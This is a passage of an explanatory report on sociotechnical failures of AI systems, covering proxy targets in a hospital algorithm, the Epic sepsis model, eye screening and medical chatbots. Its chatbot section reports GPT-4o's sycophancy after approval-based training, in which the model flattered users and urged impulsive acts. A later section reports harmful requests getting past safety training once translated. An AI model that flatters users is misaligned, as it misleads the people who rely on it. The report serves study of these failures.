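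The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a tool changes the people and institution around it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because they resent a private company's influence. One risk questionnaire asks defendants how many of their friends have been arrested. This gives them a reason to lie, and a model that assumes honest answers will be wrong if they do. Scores can also change judges' goals. Criminal law has at least seven rationales for punishment, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a dangerousness score mainly helps decide whom to keep locked up.

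The solutionism trap is failing to consider that the best solution may not involve technology. Designers who start from a model and gradually add context never ask whether to build it. A court that wants to detain fewer people before trial could release everyone charged with a nonviolent crime by default, without needing predictions about them. Selbst and colleagues therefore suggest working through the traps in reverse, starting with whether a technical solution is appropriate.

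The paper argues from examples and earlier sociology. It doesn't count how often designers fall into each trap or test whether the checklist prevents this. But the traps describe the medical practices well. The developer's test did not account for the order in which nurses rang patients, which is a framing error, and the receptionists' change of habit was a ripple effect.

### Misabstraction in a public tender

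Like programmers, officials who buy software can leave out context when they describe their needs to a supplier, who may never see the setting. De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call it a misabstraction when a simplified description omits something critical and this causes trouble once people use the resulting system. First, someone describes the setting and loses part of the information. Then the supplier's product is used in that setting, where the missing information matters.

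They applied the idea to a tender from the UWV, the Dutch public employment agency, for a recommender system that matches jobseekers to work by their skills. They concentrated on the six of the tender's 17 documents that were about system requirements. They found an omission at each of four levels.

| Level | What the tender omitted | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Any measure of how good the recommendations must be | The system works worse for some groups and nobody notices |
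| Daily operation | A clear means for caseworkers to see why the system suggested a match | Caseworkers cannot recognise or report a discriminatory pattern |
| Organisation | A way for jobseekers to complain about the system | People keep getting poor recommendations |
| Institution | Any reference to non-discrimination law | The supplier has no instruction to check for bias |

An omission at one level can cause harm at another. The tender doesn't mention non-discrimination law, so the supplier may not audit the model. The model may then favour some groups, and a jobseeker may miss vacancies that suited her.

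Technical limits do not explain these omissions. The tender covers privacy and security in detail, citing individual articles of EU data protection law, so the agency knew how to write legal duties into requirements. It could have added a paragraph requiring a complaints procedure. De Troya and colleagues suspect an institutional blind spot about discrimination, though documents alone can't show why officials left something out.

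The supplier had not yet built the system, so the study shows missing requirements but no harm. De Troya and colleagues acknowledge that the agency may already have a complaints procedure, and the law applies whether or not a tender mentions it. But because the analysis was done so early, it is largely safe from the objection that it relies on hindsight. It still depends on knowing what to look for. De Troya and colleagues drew on years of research into discrimination by hiring software and accept that their method won't find every missing factor.

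### The objection that all software abstracts

All software leaves out nearly everything about the world. A lift controller, for example, works without information about why its passengers are travelling. Omitting context is therefore not enough to explain why some programs have gaps and others don't.

Both papers accept that abstraction is unavoidable. Selbst and colleagues call it essential to computer science, and De Troya and colleagues observe that organisations rely on it too, since people in different departments can't all know the details of each other's work. Both object to abstractions that leave out something critical. But De Troya and colleagues define a misabstraction partly by the trouble it causes later, so calling an omission critical before a system is in use is a prediction.

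Selbst and colleagues offer a partial way to make such predictions. They advise designers to include at least one social element inside the boundary along with the technical ones, which keeps the problem manageable. For the pretrial tool, this could be the judge. They also recommend pilot studies to find out whether judges follow the tool's recommendations before a court adopts it fully. If judges nearly always do, the designer can safely leave their behaviour out until it changes. If they often don't, the omission is critical, and the designer learns this before the tool affects every defendant. This approach delays the tool's release and limits it to fewer courts.

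Some context is hard to model even when designers want to include it. A judge may be unable to say why she departed from a score, and a user may not have decided what Nora should know. Ackerman's explanation still applies, because the designer is aware of the need but has no way to meet it. He would have the software advise and a person decide. Selbst and colleagues are more cautious. They say there should be heavy resistance to introducing the technology at all when a system is too complex to model.

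## Prediction targets that stand in for the real need

A developer can involve the judge or the nurse in the design and still train the model to predict the wrong thing. Training needs a target, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict or maximise. Records rarely show what people need, so developers substitute a proxy, a quantity they can measure. A hospital's records, for example, show what it spent on a patient last year but not how much care she needed.

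### Equal need, unequal scores

Call the need N and the proxy Y. The records contain Y but not N, and Y depends both on N and on something else, A, such as how easily a person can get care:

Y = f(N, A)

If A is the same for everyone, sorting people by Y also sorts them by N, and the substitution does no harm. If A differs between people, those with a low A get lower scores than others who are just as ill. A more accurate model doesn't help, because it only predicts Y more accurately.

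Suppose two patients each have four chronic illnesses, and full treatment costs $2,000 a year per illness. Ann lives beside the clinic and gets all her treatment, which costs $8,000. Beth works shifts and lives two bus rides away, so she gets three quarters of hers, which costs $6,000. The hospital assigns a nurse to every patient whose predicted cost is above $7,000. Even if a model predicts both costs perfectly, Ann gets a nurse and Beth doesn't, and Beth would need a fifth illness to qualify. Here the actual cost (Y) is the share of treatment a patient gets (A) times her need (N), measured as the cost of full treatment, so N = Y / A. When A is 0.75, as it is for Beth, a patient is a third sicker than a patient like Ann with the same predicted cost.

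In requirements engineering terms, the false domain assumption is that equally ill patients cost the same. The developer can't discover that it is false by checking predictions against spending records, because the two match.

### The care-management algorithm

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this fault in a commercial product that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, products of this type score about 200 million people a year. The one they studied uses a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital in the study automatically qualified patients in the top 3% of scores and referred other patients above the 55th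 percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

Outside researchers can rarely examine a commercial algorithm, but this team had the inputs, scores and outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared each patient's score with that patient's costs and health in the year the score covered. To measure health, they counted active chronic conditions and looked at test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar.

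At the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia. Yet Black and White patients with equal scores had similar costs, at $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median, so the model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had less surgery and specialist care, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudice.

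A headcount would have missed the problem, because Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold and only 11.9% of the sample. They were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active illnesses against 1.2 for White patients. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin, and the Black share of those above the threshold rose to 46.5%. However, the simulation used illnesses from the year the score was supposed to predict, and that information would not be available in advance.

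A more realistic test was to train three new models that differed only in their target. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

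Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the proportion of selected patients who were Black. The patients selected this way accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending. That is a loss to a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues called the manufacturer's original choice to predict cost reasonable. Choosing a target therefore also means deciding what the programme is for.

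Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had drawn the same number at random from each band of scores, the share would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. If it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health in each band, the share would have been 26.9%.

After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758, and the researchers and manufacturer planned to include an improved version in a later release. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the study covered one algorithm at one medical centre.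 The national data largely resolve the concern about a single centre, though other manufacturers' products may behave differently.

Later research on this case, including *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, has studied the model's inputs as well as its target. Inputs matter because they affect how patients rank. A model given only Ann's and Beth's illnesses would predict the same cost for both. If the developer added their distance from the clinic, the model would predict spending better but rank Beth below Ann.

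### Chatbots trained on approval

A model that predicts a proxy reproduces any distortion already in the records, but training a model to maximise the proxy can make the distortion larger, because the model can learn to raise Y in ways that do nothing for N. For a chatbot, N is whether an answer serves the user, Y might be whether she clicks the thumbs-up button, and A is how pleasant the answer is to read. A chatbot trained to maximise Y can learn to flatter and agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy.

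On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

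OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In the last stage of training, the company scores a model's answers by several such signals and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

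The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard question sets, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judged that trial by clicks, preferences and usage, so it was measuring approval, which the model had already been partly trained on. None of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

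OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block a release over behavioural problems even when the figures look good. It also said it would give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some models early and announce even subtle updates.

People can prefer chatbot answers that make their judgement worse. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a chatbot that flattered them or one that didn't. Those who got the flattering one became more convinced they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet across this and two related experiments, participants trusted the flattering answers more and rated them better.

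Flattering advice may still be better than none. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people economic decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away, and asked which way they were leaning. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions made more similar decisions after using it than those who decided without a chatbot, and they were more accurate on questions with a right answer. When the researchers made the chatbot more flattering, this effect shrank and participants found the chatbot less useful, so users may like some flattery without always wanting more.

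Models vary widely in how often they flatter users. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement, and counted only unwarranted agreement. The rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Putting a short profile of the user before the message raised the rate for every model, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. These messages are harder than ordinary conversation, and companies have since replaced several of the models.

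The same study suggests that approval does not always teach flattery. In three collections of human choices between answers, people picked the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and often when agreement was justified. But for false claims about morals and relationships, visitors to a public voting site favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators on a project about diverse values leaned slightly against it. The way a developer asks for approval therefore seems to affect whether people reward flattery.

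Researchers disagree about whether sycophancy is increasing in newer models. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found less of it in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o, but still a substantial amount. Conlon and Schwardmann saw no rise over time among 102 other models. But in November Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026) reported in the Russian magazine *TechInsider* that Stanford researchers had retested 20 models, the newest from late 2026, for 50 known weaknesses and found that three had grown, including sycophancy. The studies used different questions, which could explain some of the disagreement.

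### How to check a proxy

The target that replaced cost in the hospital experiments is also a proxy. A chronic illness enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so if Beth misses an appointment, she may have three illnesses on record instead of four. Neither health nor good advice has a single exact measure. Calling a target a proxy is hardly a criticism if every target stands in for something else.

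But some proxies are much worse than others, depending on how far Y departs from N and whether the mismatch mainly affects particular people. Developers can check this in three practical ways.

One way to test a proxy is to compare it with a more direct measure of need. The hospital researchers used blood tests, and a developer without such data could have doctors examine a random sample of patients. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did something similar for chatbots by establishing whether a user's claim was sound before judging the model's agreement with it. The comparison has to be with need itself. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that cost would have passed a conventional validity check, because it is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. Direct measures can also be faulty, as the unreliable labels in Amsterdam's welfare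 data show.

Developers can also look for groups for which the proxy is more weakly linked to need, by comparing people with the same score. This doesn't necessarily require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for spotting a distorted target and tests it on 1,024 patients from the hospital case, 3% of those available. The auditor needs to know who belongs to which group, even if the model never uses that information. Hospitals record race, but they are unlikely to record whether a patient lives two bus rides away.

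The easiest check is to ask staff what they base their decisions on. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* has developers ask whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs or outcomes, and the people who run a programme can help answer that. A nurse might say that she looks for patients who keep missing appointments, and those patients may well have low bills. Caseworkers may also have aims other than the outcome a tool predicts. But staff can't report what they don't know. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have realised that a Black patient's low score could reflect a lack of treatment. Asking staff also doesn't help if managers discount their answers, as OpenAI did with its testers.

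Sometimes none of these checks is possible. A new service has no outcomes to compare and no experienced staff to ask, and it may hold no information about the groups its users belong to. Personal advice from a chatbot often has the same problem. The model answers the user directly, with no employee in between, and a user who leaves her job after asking for advice may not know for years whether she was right to.

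The remaining step is to work out how wrong the proxy would have to be to change the decision. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, recommend stating assumptions about anything unmeasured and simulating the worst case. Beth's predicted cost is $1,000 below the line. If she gets less than about 86% of the care she needs, her need is above the line. A hospital that can't rule this out shouldn't refuse her a nurse based on the score alone.

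## Systems used in settings they were not built for

A system that predicts the right thing and meets its targets in one place can fail in another, even with the same code. Selbst and colleagues called reusing a system in this way the portability trap. The new place sometimes has different data or equipment, or different people, among whom the condition the system predicts is rarer or harder to recognise. People there sometimes also respond differently to the output, because nobody is free to act on it or patients can't follow the advice.

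*Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) collects examples from studies that followed such tools over time. One hospital changed the sensitivity of a blood test while it was introducing a warning system, so the results were no longer on the scale the model was designed to use. In another case, doctors rarely saw the medical histories a tool had produced, because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them.

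### The base-rate calculation

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and staff use it on 1,000 people.

| | Half have the condition | 7% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 500 | 70 |
| Correct flags (80% of them) | 400 | 56 |
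| People without the condition | 500 | 930 |
| False flags (10% of them) | 50 | 93 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 400 / 450 = 89% | 56 / 149 = 38% |

For a base rate p, sensitivity s and specificity c, the general formula is:

share of correct flags = sp / (sp + (1 − c)(1 − p))

A flag multiplies the odds that someone has the condition by s / (1 − c), which here is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. Odds of 1 to 1 become 8 to 1, and odds of 7 to 93 become 56 to 93. The starting odds depend on how common the condition is where the test is used. The triage model kept its multiplier of 9 in the medical practices, but the starting odds there were much lower than on the benchmark, so its flags were less likely to be correct. The mismatch can also start in training, as when Amsterdam's welfare model was trained on data with a different base rate from the cases it later scored.

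Even an excellent test's positive results are often wrong when the condition is rare. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) evaluated a Google system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. For the severe forms, its sensitivity was 97.0% and its specificity 96.4%. But only 3.7% of the readable photographs showed severe disease, so 50.7% of its "severe" gradings were correct. That may be acceptable, since every patient with severe disease got a referral, but it depends on whether the local eye hospital also has room for patients referred without severe disease.

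The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from place to place. In hospitals they often don't.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it.

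In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan Medicine published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of the stays. The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, roughly double the odds across all stays.

The researchers also calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63. The AUROC doesn't depend on how common sepsis is, because it compares one patient from each group. The base rate alone therefore can't explain the drop.

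In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explained that Epic had used different data and a different definition of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model built this way is counted as correct when it flags sepsis that doctors are already treating. The Michigan team discarded scores from after the doctors had acted. They found that the model had identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, or 7% of all patients with sepsis.

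Epic replied that the researchers had set a low threshold for alerts, which produces more false positives. This argument is weak, because a higher threshold would have missed more than the 67% of cases the tool already missed, and the AUROC covers every possible threshold. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company also pointed to a study that associated the tool with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. If the alerts caused that reduction, it matters more than any accuracy figure.

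*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites tests at other hospitals in which the AUROC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Part of the reason is the mix of patients. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. A higher base rate of sepsis should make alerts more reliable, but the hospitals with more sepsis also had patients who were harder to classify.

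Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it locally. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

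| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters that had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version of the sepsis model performed better than the old one at every site. Still, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases if it had used Emory's cut-off of 37. Sepsis was least common at MetroHealth, but alerts there were more reliable than at Michigan because the model was better at ruling out sepsis in patients who didn't have it.

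The last row of the table concerns laboratory routine. The model can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a complete blood count, and hospitals differ in how fast they can get one. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a count was available. Counting these patients as missed lowers the share of Michigan's cases caught at the cut-off from 60% to about 42%.

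Results also differ between groups of patients within a hospital. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy of the model at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham without showing doctors the scores. The overall AUROC was 0.89, but 68% of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. At one cut-off, the model detected 82% of cases, and staff would have had to evaluate about nine patients for each true case. In the 2021 study, they would have had to evaluate eight patients per case, but the model detected only a third of cases. The two studies defined sepsis differently.

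### Eye screening in Thailand

Thailand has around 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the images away for assessment, and results can take ten weeks. Google's system was meant to give a result in under ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that were using the system.

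Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones to avoid inaccurate results. But nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to the MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Clinics then told those patients to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, which was hard for people without a car or time off work. Nurses wasted time retaking pictures that they thought showed healthy eyes. The system also had to upload each image, so staff at one clinic with a slow connection screened only ten patients in two hours.

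A system can stay accurate by rejecting difficult images, but the clinic still has to decide how to care for those patients. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the team changed the procedure during the study so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside the patients' records. Patients then had to travel only if they needed to.

The diagnoses themselves were accurate. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics between 2018 and 2020. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked its work, with about the same specificity. The study excluded people whose eyes the nurses couldn't photograph, so it provides little evidence about the difficulty Beede and colleagues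 had seen.

The problem of unreadable images has persisted. By the time Brant and colleagues examined the system in India, it had screened about 600,000 people there. Staff took up to three photographs of each eye and dilated the pupils if all of them failed. In a random sample from 2019 to 2023, the system still classed 20.9% of images as unreadable, compared with 13.1% for specialists. It rejected about a third of images from patients over 60. Google now licenses the model to partners in India and Thailand.

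Other companies' products have also had trouble with local conditions. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial systems on the same 250 patients in northern India, using a cheap camera. Specificity ranged from 14% to 96%. One system found disease in 89% of eyes, while a specialist found it in 27%. A fourth product, which the US regulator had approved, was withdrawn from the study after early results showed low specificity.

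### Language models in other languages

Using a chatbot in Yoruba changes the setting, even if the task is the same. Developers train chatbots mostly on English text, and languages with little text available for training are called "low-resource".

Safety training sometimes fails to carry over from English to other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small, older model that anyone can download, gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful requests in English, but gave 35 to the 375 translations of them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Leading models have mostly overcome this problem. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) reports a comparison of 13 models from 2025 and 2026 across ten languages, in which those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had gaps of no more than 1% between high- and low-resource languages. English isn't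 always the safest language. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

Models differ similarly in accuracy. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on medical questions in nine languages, and mean accuracy was lower in all eight other languages than in English. The leading proprietary models answered 79% to 84% of questions correctly in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, whereas no open or specialised medical model got above 60%. The best open or specialised model scored 21.7 percentage points lower in the worse-resourced languages than in the better-resourced ones. A hospital that picks an open model for its English score could therefore end up with one that serves its Zulu-speaking patients poorly.

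Results also depend on the task. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on translating 22 medical documents into eight languages and found no significant difference between high- and low-resource languages in how well the meaning was preserved. But models that reason about a medical problem may answer in the wrong language, which makes even a correct answer useless to a patient who can't read it. *CURE-Med* (2026) found this in several proprietary models with questions in Amharic, and with questions in Hausa even when the reasoning was fairly accurate.

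Developers often don't say where they expect people to use their systems. Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles (2026), in *Whose Good, Whose Place?*, surveyed 112 papers on AI agents for social good, relying mainly on titles and abstracts. Of these, 82 named no place, and only 28 reported any real-world use or small-scale test. Papers about institutions and social policy named a place least often, although laws and public services differ greatly between countries.

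### What local retraining can fix

One remedy is for each deployer to retrain the model on its own records. This makes most sense when its patients differ from those in the original training data, because the model can learn what illness looks like among them. Retraining can also help a model work in other languages. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports that training on medical data in many languages improved models' performance by nearly 40% on average, and more than tripled it in some low-resource languages.

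The sepsis results don't show how much retraining helped, because Epic also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis when it introduced local training. All four health systems in the 2026 study retrained the new model, so Wong and colleagues couldn't say how it performs without local training. The differences between the four sites remained large after retraining.

Retraining also does not change how rare a condition is, and the rarer the condition, the larger the share of alerts that are false. If 3% of patients have sepsis, an alert must multiply a patient's odds of having it by about 32 for half of the alerts to be correct. With MetroHealth's retrained model, which had the best specificity of the four, an alert multiplied the odds by about 15. Small hospitals may also have too few cases to train a model on. Mass General Brigham trained its copy on about 250,000 encounters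 from the whole group, but its two critical access hospitals (a category of small rural hospital) had 102 sepsis cases between them during the test.

Retraining fixes only part of the problem when data and equipment differ. A model can learn the scale of a new blood test, at least until the laboratory changes it again, but it can't learn from a blood count that nobody has taken, and retraining doesn't speed up a slow internet connection. Duggal and colleagues sealed the windows of two clinics to make dark rooms, and had patients sit in the dark for at least two minutes before being photographed so that their pupils widened. The company behind the best of the three systems also spent four months revising it before a rural health centre began using it. The system accepted nearly every photograph taken there, including those of almost all of the 50 eyes that human graders considered unreadable,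 many of which had cataracts.

Retraining a model does not change how people respond to its output, and their responses can distort the data used to retrain it again. Wong and colleagues warn that alerts may prompt doctors to order more antibiotics and cultures, which are part of the definition of a sepsis case. A hospital that retrains on those records could be teaching the model to predict the effects of its own alerts. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, so the effect was probably small at their sites. They did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

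At the rural health centre in India, the system and its operators referred 64 patients to an eye doctor. The researchers reached 28 of them by telephone a month later, and only nine had followed the advice. Eleven of the others said it was harvest season. Changing how patients get their results can improve follow-up more than changing the model. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* cites a study in Rwanda in which 51.5% of patients attended their referral when they got an AI-supported result immediately, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human to grade the images.

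## Why people assisted by a model do worse than the model alone

How well a model answers medical questions by itself is a poor guide to how well people do with its help, because a chatbot's users decide which symptoms to mention and how to interpret the reply. When a nurse photographs a patient's eyes, by contrast, the patient only has to act on the result. More than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about health every day, according to OpenAI figures in Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?* (2026).

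### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between assisted people and the model alone in a randomised trial run from Oxford. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK worked through one or two of ten written scenarios as if they were the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do on a five-step scale, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice.

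Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering, and an answer counted as correct if it named any condition on their combined list. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service site. Each group gave 600 answers.

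The researchers also put the scenarios and questions directly to the models, with no user in between.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
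| User chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When people used the models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, some 26 percentage points lower. The share fell by at least another 34 points in the users' final answers. The control group did better than the users of any of the models. Their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, and they also named more of the dangerous conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

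The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care. About 43% of all answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. Bean and colleagues tell readers on their project's website that they are better off with online searches or their own judgement than with a chatbot. The results support that advice for naming conditions, but not for deciding whether to go to hospital, which probably matters more to a patient.

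### What users left out and what they did not take up

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, to find out where they went wrong. In 16, the user's first message left out some of the information the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, although all three details could have pointed to gallstones. Patients often don't know which details are important, so doctors interview them.

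In two other conversations, users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario came from bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o advised the first user to lie down in a dark room and correctly advised the second to seek emergency care. Only the second user had written that the headache came on suddenly, so the model may have been reacting to a real difference, although the researchers present the two answers as an example of inconsistency. If so, its mistake was to reassure the first user without asking how the headache had started.

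Some errors were unrelated to missing symptoms. One model gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the case. In another conversation, a model gave a UK participant part of an American telephone number and recommended the Australian emergency line.

Users often failed to pick the right condition even when a model suggested it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The models did not make it clear enough which suggestion mattered. Some users had also narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. One user explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

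How the researchers measured success may explain part of the drop. They asked the models directly to name the relevant conditions, whereas someone who only wants to know whether to go to hospital may never ask a chatbot for a diagnosis. This can't explain all of it, because the control group answered the same questions and named more conditions. A bigger limitation is that the participants were acting from a script and were healthy enough to do an online task for £2.25. A frightened person in pain might leave out more details, or try harder to get a useful answer.

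Doctors have a similar problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians with a language model only slightly outperformed physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Professionals can also make mistakes by relying too much on a model's output.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers usually test medical knowledge with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 such questions from MedQA, a widely used benchmark, choosing questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly scored above the human pass mark of 60%, but these scores were largely unrelated to how well users did. In several cases a model answered more than 80% of the questions about a condition correctly, while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. The writer of an exam question has already selected the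 important findings and supplied a short list of possible answers, so the question doesn't test whether the model can get the symptoms from a user or whether the user can understand its reply.

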